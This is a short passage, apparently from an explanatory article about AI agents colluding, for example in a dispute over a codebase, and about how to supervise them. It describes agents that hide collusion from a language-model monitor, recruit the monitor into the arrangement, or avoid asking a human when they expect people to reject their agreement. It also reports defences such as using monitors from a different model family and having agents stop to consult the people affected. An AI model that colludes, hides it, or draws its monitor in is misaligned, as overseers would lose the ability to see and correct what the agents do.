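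Supervision has a similar problem. Adding another language model to watch for collusion may not help if the agents still do better by colluding, because they then have a reason to hide it or to bring the monitor into the arrangement. Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models, which are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time as the agents. In disputes like the one over the codebase, developers could also require agents to stop and bring any agreement to the people affected before carrying it out. Many of Anthropic's agents asked for a human without being told to, but an agent that expects people to reject the agreement has a reason not to ask.
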